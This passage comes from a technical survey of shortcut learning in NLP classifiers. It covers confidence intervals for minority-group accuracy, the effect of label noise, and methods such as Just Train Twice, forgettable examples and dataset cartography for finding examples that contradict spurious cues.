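For subject antonyms, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 14 and then to 4 as the definition of the shortcut gets looser. The looser definitions include pairs like "A man is talking" and "A man is talking to a woman", where "woman" doesn't replace "man". BERT seems to classify such pairs fairly well, and its errors are concentrated in pairs where one subject replaces the other. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a shortcut, since the researcher may have defined the shortcut too loosely.

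### How many examples are behind the percentages

Friedman and colleagues don't report how many validation examples they used to compute each accuracy, but their training counts allow a rough estimate. The estimates and intervals in this part do not come from their paper.

The SNLI training sample has 50 minority examples for the verb antonym. The validation sample is about a quarter as large, so it should have roughly a dozen. BERT's accuracy on them is 55.6% and RoBERTa's is 66.7%. If each figure comes from a single training run, the only group sizes under 20 that can produce both are 9 and 18. If there are nine examples, BERT got five right and RoBERTa got six, so the 11-point difference between them is one sentence pair.

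A confidence interval shows how far such a score might be from the accuracy on a very large sample of the same kind. The textbook formula works badly for small groups and for accuracies near 0 or 1. (If BERT had got all nine right, the interval would have had no width at all.) Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several alternatives in simulations and found that the Wilson interval was among the more accurate:

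[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, *n* is the number of examples, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula moves the estimate closer to one half, especially when *n* is small.

| Feature | Minority examples in training | Estimated number in validation | BERT accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb antonym | 50 | 9 | 55.6% | 27% to 81% |
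| Subject antonym | 108 | 26 | 61.5% | 43% to 78% |
| Discussion topics | 373 | About 100 | 56.9% | 47% to 66% |

If the verb antonym group has 18 examples instead of nine, its interval is 34% to 75%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. For five correct answers out of nine, this interval is 21% to 86%.

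The gap for verb antonyms is almost certainly real. BERT got only one of the around 160 examples in the supporting group wrong, and its 99.4% accuracy is well above the top of even the widest interval. But the gap could be anything from about 15 points to more than 70, while the figure for discussion topics is much less uncertain. Ranking classifiers by groups this small would also be unwise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports this problem with image classifiers, where the validation data had too few minority examples to choose models or tune their settings reliably.

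### When the recorded label is wrong

A minority example may contradict the shortcut simply because it is mislabeled, and more data would not solve this problem.

Suppose that 1,000 texts share a feature and that there are two possible labels. The majority label is correct for 950 of the texts, and the other label is correct for 50. Annotators record the wrong label for 4% of the texts in each group.

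| | Recorded as supporting | Recorded as minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label is correct (950) | 912 | 38 |
| Other label is correct (50) | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 914 | 86 |
| Perfect classifier agrees with the record | 912 (99.8%) | 48 (56%) |

A classifier that always answers correctly would score 99.8% on the supporting examples and 56% on the minority examples, nearly the same as BERT's scores for the verb antonym. Wrong labels could therefore explain BERT's scores, but the scores alone don't show whether they do.

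The annotators in this example are no worse at labelling minority texts. The errors pile up in the minority group because there are so many more supporting texts to mislabel. If a share *m* of the texts with the feature truly belongs to the minority and annotators get a share *e* of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier's accuracy on the recorded minority examples is

m(1 − e) / [ m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e ]

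With *m* at 5%, this is 84% when 1% of labels are wrong and exactly 50% when 5% are wrong. Stronger shortcuts have a smaller *m*, so less label noise is needed to create a large gap. Researchers also most expect to find a large gap when the shortcut is strong.

It is hard to say how often NLI labels are wrong, because annotators also disagree for good reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and explained each label, then judged all the explanations, including their own, at least a month later. The study counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it for that pair still stood by their explanation. By this definition, 129 of 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. In one case, an annotator had labelled a pair about Jesuits in Asia as entailment, but the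 explanation was about a speaker who "does not understand" and seems to belong to another pair.

That rate is too high to apply to MNLI as a whole. The researchers drew their pairs from an existing collection of examples with low annotator agreement, and they counted errors in the new labels rather than the original ones. Still, an assumption of 4% does not seem too high.

Research on shortcuts has mostly paid little attention to label noise in minority groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes noise concentrated in these groups as an overlooked problem, and notes that a standard image benchmark already contains mislabelled examples. When a group of text examples is small, someone can read them and recheck the labels, which would take a few minutes for nine verb antonym pairs.

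### When minority examples are harder

Even with perfect labels, the two groups can differ in difficulty. When a hypothesis replaces "man" with "woman", the pair is usually a plain contradiction. For another label to be correct, the premise generally has to be more complicated, for example by mentioning a second person the hypothesis could be about. A classifier that never used the antonym as a cue might still make more errors on those pairs, and so might a person reading quickly.

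The groups also have different labels by construction. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of contradictions right but wrongly answers "contradiction" for 15% of all other pairs, whether or not they contain an antonym. It would score 95% on the supporting examples and at most 85% on the minority examples, even though antonyms don't affect its answers.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava use a better-controlled comparison as a screening test before they rewrite any texts. Among examples that have the feature but not its associated label, they measure how often the classifier wrongly predicts that label, and they compare this with the rate among examples without the feature. They don't fully define the second group, but it presumably also excludes examples with the associated label, since otherwise correct predictions would count as evidence of a shortcut. In the example above, the test would compare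 15% with 15% and find no difference. It also ignores errors where the classifier wrongly predicts a different label, such as labeling a neutral pair as entailment.

To decide whether the difference could be chance, they use a one-sided test for two proportions:

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

Here r₁ and r₀ are the rates with and without the feature, n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, and *r* is the rate in the two groups combined. A feature passes if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, which requires a *z* above about 2.33.

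All ten of their MNLI features passed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa. This is better evidence than a gap between supporting and minority examples. The test is probably conservative in one respect, because it uses training examples. The classifiers had already seen the labels of these examples, so they should make fewer errors on them than on new text.

But the test doesn't account for how difficult the examples are. One of the ten features is true when the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. When a pair without this feature isn't an entailment, that is often obvious because the sentences are about different things. Even a careful reader would make more false "entailment" judgements when the sentences look alike.

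It also doesn't account for wrong labels. For example, we can add 1,000 texts without the feature, half with each label, to the 1,000 from before, again with 4% of the labels wrong. A perfect classifier predicts the majority label for 38 of the 86 recorded minority examples (44%), but for only 20 of the 500 texts without the feature that are recorded with the other label (4%). This difference gives a *z* of about 11.5, so the feature would pass easily even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

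Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that something other than the feature could explain a higher rate, and they treat a pass only as a reason to test further. This caution seems justified because eight of their IMDb word lists also passed but then failed the rewriting test.

### Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments

Worst-group accuracy extends the comparison to several features at once. For CivilComments, *WILDS* forms 16 groups by splitting the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic. A comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups, and one that mentions none belongs to no group.

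Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in the ordinary way, with three training runs each. BERT's accuracy averaged 92.6% over all comments but only 59.0% on its worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.7%, even though RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS (74.5% against 52.4%). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pre-training helps against word overlap but doesn't weaken the link between identities and toxicity.

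The results don't fit that conclusion well. The minority examples for the identity shortcut are harmless comments, but BERT was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians. If BERT relied on the shortcut there, it would have classified more of them correctly. Mentions of Christians may go with the non-toxic label, unlike identity mentions in general, but the rarity of toxic comments in the dataset is a simpler explanation. A classifier that rarely predicts "toxic" will miss many toxic comments, whoever they mention.

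Results in *WILDS* support the simpler explanation. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on its worst group. Training it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using the identity annotations, raised its worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, so much of the original gap seems to come from label imbalance. *WILDS* adds that some groups may be harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more about comments that mention a particular identity.

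Ravuru and Srivastava tried a training method meant to weaken shortcuts, once with their own features and once with each of three simpler feature sets. Compared with the average for the three simpler sets, the classifier trained with their features was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic groups. They interpret this as a sign that it had weakened the link between identity and toxicity more. If so, weakening the shortcut can lower worst-group accuracy, and false alarms on non-toxic comments are a better measure of reliance on the shortcut.

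Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a more general check on whether a correlation is what makes the worst group hard. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, so that the shortcut pays off less. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group:

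K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ]

A high *K* means that the reweighted model fits the worst group better, which suggests that the correlation caused the poor performance on that group. CivilComments has a *K* of 1.00. For MNLI, with negation as the shortcut, *K* is −0.15, so the reweighting did not help and the worst group may be hard for other reasons.

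Neither value is conclusive. Reweighting small groups on CivilComments also balances the toxic and non-toxic labels, so the 1.00 may partly reflect the label imbalance. On MNLI, the reweighted model may still have used negation. The worst group in Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI results, neutral pairs with a negation word, does suit a test of the shortcut, since negation predicts contradiction. BERT scored 62.1% on this group and RoBERTa 71.3%, but it has only 87 examples, and a Wilson interval for BERT's score is about 52% to 72%.

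## Finding minority examples when the shortcut is unknown

The comparisons in the previous section all start from a known feature, but researchers can also look for likely minority examples when the shortcut is unknown. In most of these methods, they train a model that will probably learn little beyond the shortcut, because it is small, is trained only briefly or sees only part of the input. They then collect the examples that the model gets wrong.

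A proof in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) shows why this can work. Suppose there are two labels, every example has a feature that points to one of them, and a model predicts that label except with a small probability ε. The model then gets supporting examples wrong with probability ε and minority examples wrong with probability 1 − ε. If minority examples make up a share *m* of the data, their share of the model's errors follows the label-noise formula from the previous section, with ε in place of *e*. That share is high when ε is much smaller than *m*, but with *m* at 5% and ε at 20% it is only 17%. Minority examples are then more than three times as common among the errors as in the data, but most of the errors are still on supporting examples.

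*NeuronTune* (2025) gives conditions under which more than half of the examples a model gets wrong contradict the shortcut. Among other things, the shortcut must hold in over three quarters of the examples and be a much less noisy signal than the real evidence. Text datasets often don't meet these conditions. For example, a subject antonym occurs in only 1.9% of the SNLI pairs that Friedman and colleagues studied, so most of a model's errors would be on pairs where that shortcut doesn't apply.

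### Forgettable examples

In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) train a model for five epochs (passes through the training data) and record after each epoch which training examples it classifies correctly. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at some point and wrong later, or never gets it right.

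They mostly use models much weaker than BERT. One is a bag-of-words model, which represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors and so ignores word order. It can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", but it can learn that similar sets of words often indicate entailment. Another is a BiLSTM, an older network that reads words in order. Weak models also memorise less, so they leave more examples unlearned.

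To check what the method selects, the researchers compared word overlap and negation across labels. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined. The results for MNLI were as follows.

| Set | Pairs | Overlap, entailment | Overlap, other labels | Negation word, contradiction | Negation word, other labels |
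|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 392,703 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Forgettable, bag of words | 63,390 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Forgettable, BiLSTM | 46,740 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Forgettable, BERT | 17,748 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Entailments have more overlap than other pairs in the full data but less in the two sets from the weak models, so these two sets must contain more minority examples than a random sample would. In BERT's own set, overlap is not linked to entailment, and negation is still slightly associated with contradiction.

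These averages reveal little about individual examples, though. Only about one in nine pairs in the bag-of-words set has a negation word, so the rest can't be minority examples for the negation shortcut. Wrong labels could also reverse the averages. If a set contained only ordinary pairs with their entailment and non-entailment labels swapped, its average overlap would be about 0.22 for pairs labeled entailment and 0.33 for the others.

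The choice of weak model also limits which shortcuts the method can find. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that further training on the forgettable examples from a bag-of-words model didn't help BERT on MNLI pairs that are hard for a hypothesis-only model. BERT improved on those pairs only when the forgettable examples came from a BiLSTM given just the hypothesis.

### Low confidence during training

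Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. They train RoBERTa on the full dataset and, at the end of each epoch, record the probability it gives to an example's recorded label. Over *E* epochs, the example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

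σ = √( (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² )

Here pₑ is the probability after epoch *e*. An example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of about 0.02, so it is "hard to learn". An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.30, so it is "ambiguous". Most examples are "easy to learn", with high confidence and low variability.

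Both measures are fairly stable across runs with different random starting points. On WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for each measure. An example can still move between regions when the model's architecture changes.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, treat a fixed share of the data, the examples with the lowest confidence, as minority examples. For MNLI, this share is 21%. They don't train the model on test examples, but they run it on them after each epoch and average the probabilities, as they do for training examples.

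Swayamdipta and colleagues interpret low confidence differently, as a sign that the label may be wrong. To test this, they flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier using only the confidence score then separated flipped examples from clean ones perfectly on a small balanced test.

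They applied this classifier to the original SNLI data, where it flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. The 95% Wilson interval for the 76% figure is roughly 63% to 86%. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples therefore probably outnumber clean minority examples at the extreme low end of the confidence scale. The flagged examples are only about 3% of SNLI, so a selection as large as 21% would contain a smaller share of bad examples, but nobody has relabelled a sample to measure how much smaller.

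### Failures of a model that sees part of the input

A hypothesis-only model can also identify minority examples. In test data, these are the examples the model misclassifies, which is how Gururangan and colleagues got their "hard" subset of SNLI. This may not work on the model's own training data, because the model may have memorised the labels and would then misclassify almost nothing. Reif and Schwartz therefore average the hypothesis-only model's confidence over the epochs and again take the lowest-scoring examples. For QQP, they train the model on the first question of each pair.

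This method is good at finding hypotheses with a misleading cue, such as a negation word in an entailment pair. But a hypothesis-only model has to guess when the hypothesis contains no cue, so some of the pairs it gets wrong have no shortcut feature. It also can't detect word overlap, which requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues use the errors of an ordinary classifier that has barely started training. The method, Just Train Twice, has two stages.

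1. Fine-tune BERT for one or two epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies. Stopping early matters, because a fully trained model can fit nearly every training example and leave nothing to collect.
2. Train a second model on the full data, with extra copies of the collected examples.

The researcher chooses the number of epochs and copies that give the second model the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group annotations. The training data need no annotations, but someone must already suspect a particular shortcut to annotate the validation set. On Waterbirds, an image dataset where the background predicts the type of bird, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with this tuning and 62.5% when the researchers tuned for average accuracy.

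Because their datasets have known groups, Liu and colleagues could check which examples the first stage selects. They report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the selected examples divided by its share of the training data. On MNLI, the first stage selected 67.1% of neutral pairs with a negation word, and this group's enrichment was 2.2. Dividing 67.1% by 2.2 implies that the first stage selected about 30% of the training set. The last column below uses that estimate.

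| MNLI group | Enrichment | Approximate share selected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 2.2 | 67% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 41% |
| Entailment, negation | 1.14 | 35% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 33% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 22% |
| Contradiction, negation | 0.19 | 6% |

The selected pairs include almost no supporting examples for the negation shortcut, as intended. Of the two minority groups, neutral pairs with negation are clearly overrepresented, but entailments with negation are hardly more common than in a random selection. Together, the two groups make up only about 3% of the selected pairs. Some of the rest may be minority examples for other shortcuts, but this check can't identify them.

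The CivilComments results are less encouraging. Every group of toxic comments has an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity the comments mention, and every group of non-toxic comments is below 0.1. By the same calculation, the first stage selected about 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones, even though the non-toxic ones are the minority examples for the identity shortcut. The briefly trained model seems to have labelled almost everything non-toxic, so its errors are toxic comments, the rarer class. Liu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for two groups of images that were overrepresented even though they fit the shortcut.

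### Clustering the classifier's representations

Reif and Schwartz also propose a method that doesn't depend directly on errors. They group similar examples and look for labels that are unusual within a group. They measure similarity using the vector that RoBERTa computes to summarise a whole input.

Clustering the vectors of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the task puts examples with different labels in different clusters, because fine-tuning teaches the model to separate the labels. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, standard clustering algorithms produced clusters in which less than 5% of examples on average had a label other than the most common one, which left few minority examples to select.

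Reif and Schwartz get more mixed clusters with an algorithm called DeepCluster.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on the task and cluster its vectors into 1,500 small clusters.
2. Take a fresh pre-trained RoBERTa and train it for one epoch to predict each example's cluster number. This second model never sees the task labels.
3. Group the second model's vectors into ten final clusters.
4. Find the most common label in each cluster and mark the examples with other labels as minority examples.

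On SST-2, the average share of less common labels rose to 15%. A test example joins the cluster of its nearest training example, measured by the distance between their vectors. It counts as a minority example if its label differs from the cluster's most common one.

The method marks 21% of the MNLI training pairs and 18% of the QQP pairs. It would have marked over 40% of the training data in two other NLI datasets, ANLI and WANLI, so there the researchers selected only examples with the least common label in each cluster.

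The clusters have no names, and with only ten of them, each must mix many features, so "minority" has a looser meaning here than in the previous section. The researchers also chose the method's settings on SST-2 by looking for the largest drop in accuracy when they removed the marked examples from training. This favours settings that find difficult examples, whatever makes them difficult.

### How far the methods agree

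The methods differ in what they require and in the shortcuts they are likely to miss.

| Method | What to train | What to choose | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable examples | A small model | The type of model | Shortcuts the small model can't learn |
| Low confidence | The usual classifier | Share of data to select | Minority examples the classifier learns quickly |
| Partial-input failures | A model that sees part of the input | Which part, and share to select | Word overlap |
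| Just Train Twice | The usual classifier, briefly | When to stop, using group annotations | Shortcuts the annotations don't cover |
| Clustering | Two models | Number of clusters and other settings | Shortcuts that don't affect the clusters |

Reif and Schwartz applied three of the methods to the same datasets, selecting almost equal numbers of examples with each. They don't report how many examples the selections share, but they do report how accurately a larger RoBERTa model, trained on the full data, classifies each selection.

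| Validation examples | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Low confidence | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Partial-input failures | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Clustering | 71.9% | 73.5% |

The selections differ in how many of the larger model's errors they contain. The MNLI validation set has 9,815 pairs, and each selection has about 2,050. The model makes an estimated 940 errors on the full set. The low-confidence selection contains about 830 of them, the clustering selection about 570, and the partial-input failures about 420. A random selection of the same size would contain about 200.

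Low confidence therefore seems to measure mostly how difficult an example is for RoBERTa models, which may or may not be due to shortcuts. The error counts also imply that the low-confidence and clustering selections share at least 460 pairs, but this is only weak evidence that they agree, because two random selections would share about 430.

### Telling minority examples from wrong labels and hard examples

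A model that follows the shortcut will predict the wrong label for a minority example. Its prediction will also contradict the label of a mislabelled supporting example, so its predictions can't distinguish the two. In the worked example from the previous section, nearly half of the recorded minority examples were mislabelled supporting examples. Clustering has the same problem, because a mislabelled text will usually sit among similar texts with the right label. Examples that are hard for other reasons mainly affect methods based on errors or confidence.

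Minority examples can also be mistaken for labelling errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering out suspected errors can remove a minority group from the data entirely.

Several papers from 2026 try to separate minority examples from mislabelled ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* compares each training example with known minority examples that have the same label. A picture of a landbird on land that someone has labelled "waterbird" gets little weight, because it doesn't resemble real waterbirds on land. When the researchers flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.3% with their method, but from 88.3% to 52.9% with one that gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. Their method needs a validation set with correct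 labels and group annotations, so it doesn't help when the shortcut is unknown. They also added label noise only to image datasets.

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for minority examples without using group annotations. They collect candidates from several models, then test the candidates in the classifier they want to correct.

1. In each model's representation of the data, find the centre of every class. An example is a candidate if it is closer to the centre of another class than to its own.
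2. Rescale the classifier's features to shrink the differences between the candidates and the rest of their class.
3. Keep a candidate only if it was on the wrong side in the classifier's original features and the rescaling brings it back to the class on its label.

A mislabelled example should usually fail the last step, because the real evidence still points to another class once the shortcut is weaker. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it with wrong labels. Their closest experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with candidates from one extra model. When they replaced these candidates with random ones, the last step raised worst-group accuracy from 77.1% to 83.4%. With the original candidates, accuracy was 85.9% with or without the step. The step does seem to protect against useless candidates, but labelling errors differ from random candidates because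 they tend to look like minority examples.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that common scores for selecting training data mostly track spurious features and don't capture how hard the real evidence is to learn. They propose measuring spurious features and this difficulty separately.

Few studies count how many of the selected examples are minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports this count for a method that selects training images whose classification changes easily under small disturbances. On Waterbirds, the method found 70.4% of the minority examples, but only 169 of the 462 images it selected (36.6%) belonged to a minority group. Delzer and Bender also found that an automatic tool for sorting images into groups performed poorly when the features were complex or the minority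 groups very small.

For text, the relabelling of SNLI examples by Swayamdipta and colleagues still seems to be the most direct evidence. A researcher could repeat it with little effort on any selected set, relabelling a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. This doesn't identify which shortcut the correctly labelled examples contradict, so someone still has to look for a feature they share, perhaps with the word counts or grammar patterns described earlier, before testing whether the classifier relies on it.

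## Experiments that change the training data

A classifier may score low on minority examples because it follows the shortcut, or because those examples are harder or mislabelled. Researchers who can retrain the classifier can separate these explanations by training the same model on two versions of the data that differ in how often the shortcut fails, then testing both classifiers on the same examples. Hard or mislabelled test examples lower both scores, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference between the two scores.

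Retraining produces a new classifier, so the experiment shows what a model learns from a particular dataset, but not whether the original classifier's prediction for a particular text depends on the shortcut.

How far a prediction should shift depends on how unevenly the feature is spread across the labels. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive a formula for tasks with two labels. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

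log-odds from the classifier = log-odds justified by the content + λ

λ = log [ p(feature | label 1) / p(feature | label 0) ]

Suppose 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones are slangy. Then λ is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the content alone makes a slangy review 80% likely to be negative, the classifier will still label it positive, with a probability of 69%. If the shares are 60% and 40%, λ is only 0.41, and the classifier gives the same review a 27% probability of being positive. With no minority examples, λ is infinite and the content no longer affects the prediction.

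The formula assumes that the classifier's probabilities match the training data exactly and that, among examples with the same label, the feature is unrelated to the rest of the relevant content. The second assumption can be nearly true of a writing style but not of word overlap, which is related to what the two sentences mean. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for word overlap.

### Removing minority examples

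Pre-trained models do better on HANS than models without pre-training. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues tried to find out why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model five times each on MNLI and QQP and averaged the percentage accuracies.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
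| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

One possible explanation for the HANS scores is that pre-training on so much text lets a model handle patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues suspected instead that pre-trained models learn more from the few minority examples in that data, such as the 727 MNLI pairs with complete word overlap that aren't entailments.

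To test this, they ranked all neutral and contradictory MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then removed increasing numbers of the highest-overlap pairs and retrained the models. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference.

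This is good evidence for their explanation, but 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the experiment also removed many pairs with only partial overlap. The 727 pairs can't be the whole source of the models' ability. Random removal is also an imperfect control, because it doesn't change the balance of labels. Every pair removed from the top of the list was a non-entailment, which raised the share of entailments in the training data from a third to almost 36%. A shift that small seems unlikely to push the models down to chance.

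The results on the three types of HANS example support the same conclusion. About 85% of the 727 pairs resemble only the type in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that type, but only 59.1% and 52.7% on the two types where the hypothesis copies a continuous stretch of the premise.

Tu and colleagues ran a smaller, more precise removal experiment on QQP. Training a BERT-base classifier on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS had raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%, and they wanted to know where that gain came from.

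| Removed from training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 QQP minority examples | 38.2% |
| 228 random QQP examples | 44.3% |
| 727 MNLI minority examples | 44.3% |
| 727 random MNLI examples | 45.0% |

In each of the 228 QQP pairs, the two questions have exactly the same words but different meanings. These pairs make up only about one in 1,600 QQP training pairs, but most of the gain disappeared without them. Accuracy on QQP stayed at 91.3%, so the ordinary validation score did not reflect this loss.

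### Minority examples take longer to learn

Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for 20 epochs. Here they counted non-entailments with at least 80% overlap as minority examples. Overall validation accuracy stopped improving after about five epochs, but accuracy on the minority examples kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise notes that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs greatly improves its HANS accuracy.

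Researchers usually stop training after three or four epochs. BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in the original test by McCoy and colleagues and 62.5% here, and this practice probably explains part of the difference. A low score after three epochs may therefore reflect the length of training as much as the model or the data. Choosing the stopping point by ordinary validation accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because that accuracy levels off before the classifier has learned the exceptions.

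Accuracy on PAWS improved much less than on HANS, even with the larger models. This may be partly because QQP contains only 247 relevant minority examples, but the PAWS pattern also seems harder to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 PAWS pairs and on an equal number of HANS pairs. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS, even with all the training pairs.

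HANS is generated from a small set of templates, and its sentences average 9.2 words. The PAWS questions average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar, and models did worse on the longer, more complicated ones. A classifier may therefore need far more minority examples to stop relying on one shortcut than another. Because HANS has so few templates, a score of 100% on HANS after training on it is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond those templates.

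### Training only on supporting examples

Reif and Schwartz go further and remove every minority example they can identify. They train a classifier on the remaining supporting examples and test it only on minority examples. To identify minority examples without naming a shortcut, they use the three methods from the previous section (clustering, partial-input failures and low confidence during training).

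They did this for four datasets (MNLI, QQP, ANLI and WANLI) and two models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, a later model of the same general design. Accuracy on minority examples fell by an average of 31.8 points with clustering, 15.8 with partial-input failures and 10.1 with low confidence, compared with training on the full data. As a control, they trained on random subsets of the same size. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the minority examples of two datasets.

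| Minority examples in the test | Trained on a random subset | Trained on supporting examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, clustering | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| MNLI, partial-input failures | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| MNLI, low confidence | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| QQP, clustering | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| QQP, partial-input failures | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| QQP, low confidence | 57.8% | 49.0% |

Classifiers trained on the random subsets did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of training data isn't the cause. The classifiers trained only on supporting examples had also learned the task. RoBERTa-large trained this way averaged 88.4% on the ordinary MNLI validation set, compared with 90.4% after training on everything.

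The 31.3% on QQP is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the classifier must have been predicting the majority label of each cluster much of the time. But this doesn't prove that the clusters represent shortcuts. If every training text about a topic has the same label, a classifier will tend to associate the topic with that label, whether or not the topic is real evidence for it. The drop is also large partly because Reif and Schwartz chose clustering settings to produce large drops. The drop may be smaller for low-confidence examples because many of them have wrong or disputed labels, which better training data wouldn't help much with.

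HANS tests for a known shortcut, word overlap. The full-data classifier got 56.5% of the HANS non-entailments right, and the one trained on a random subset got 55.7%. The classifier trained on the supporting examples from clustering got 2.9%. All three got 99.8% of the entailments right. The clustering method had no information about word overlap, but it had evidently removed most of the examples that teach a model not to rely on it. The result also shows that a classifier with near-chance accuracy on HANS answers "entailment" almost every time.

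Reif and Schwartz then put back some of the minority examples found by clustering. Returning 20% of them closed about half of the gap. In MNLI, that is about 16,500 pairs, or 5% of the resulting training set. Further additions helped less, and even with 70% of the minority examples returned, the classifier still performed worse than one trained on the full dataset. A model seems to learn most of what it will learn about when the shortcut fails from the first few thousand exceptions, though a random 20% probably also includes examples of most of the common patterns.

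Training methods meant to weaken shortcuts hardly helped when the minority examples were missing from the training data. One method gave less weight to training examples that a weak model found easy, and another kept only the third of examples on which the model's confidence varied most. Their accuracy on the MNLI minority examples found by clustering was 50.7% and 51.4% respectively, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training. This fits the removal experiments, since reweighting can do little when a dataset contains almost no exceptions to the shortcut.

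### Extra training on minority examples

If too few minority examples are the problem, training more on them should help. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs. They then fine-tuned it for three more epochs, with a smaller learning rate, on only the forgettable examples, which are those that a model forgets or never learns.

| Second round of fine-tuning | MNLI | HANS |
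|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| 63,390 forgettable examples, bag-of-words model | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| 46,740 forgettable examples, BiLSTM | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| 17,748 forgettable examples, BERT itself | 83.0% | 68.9% |

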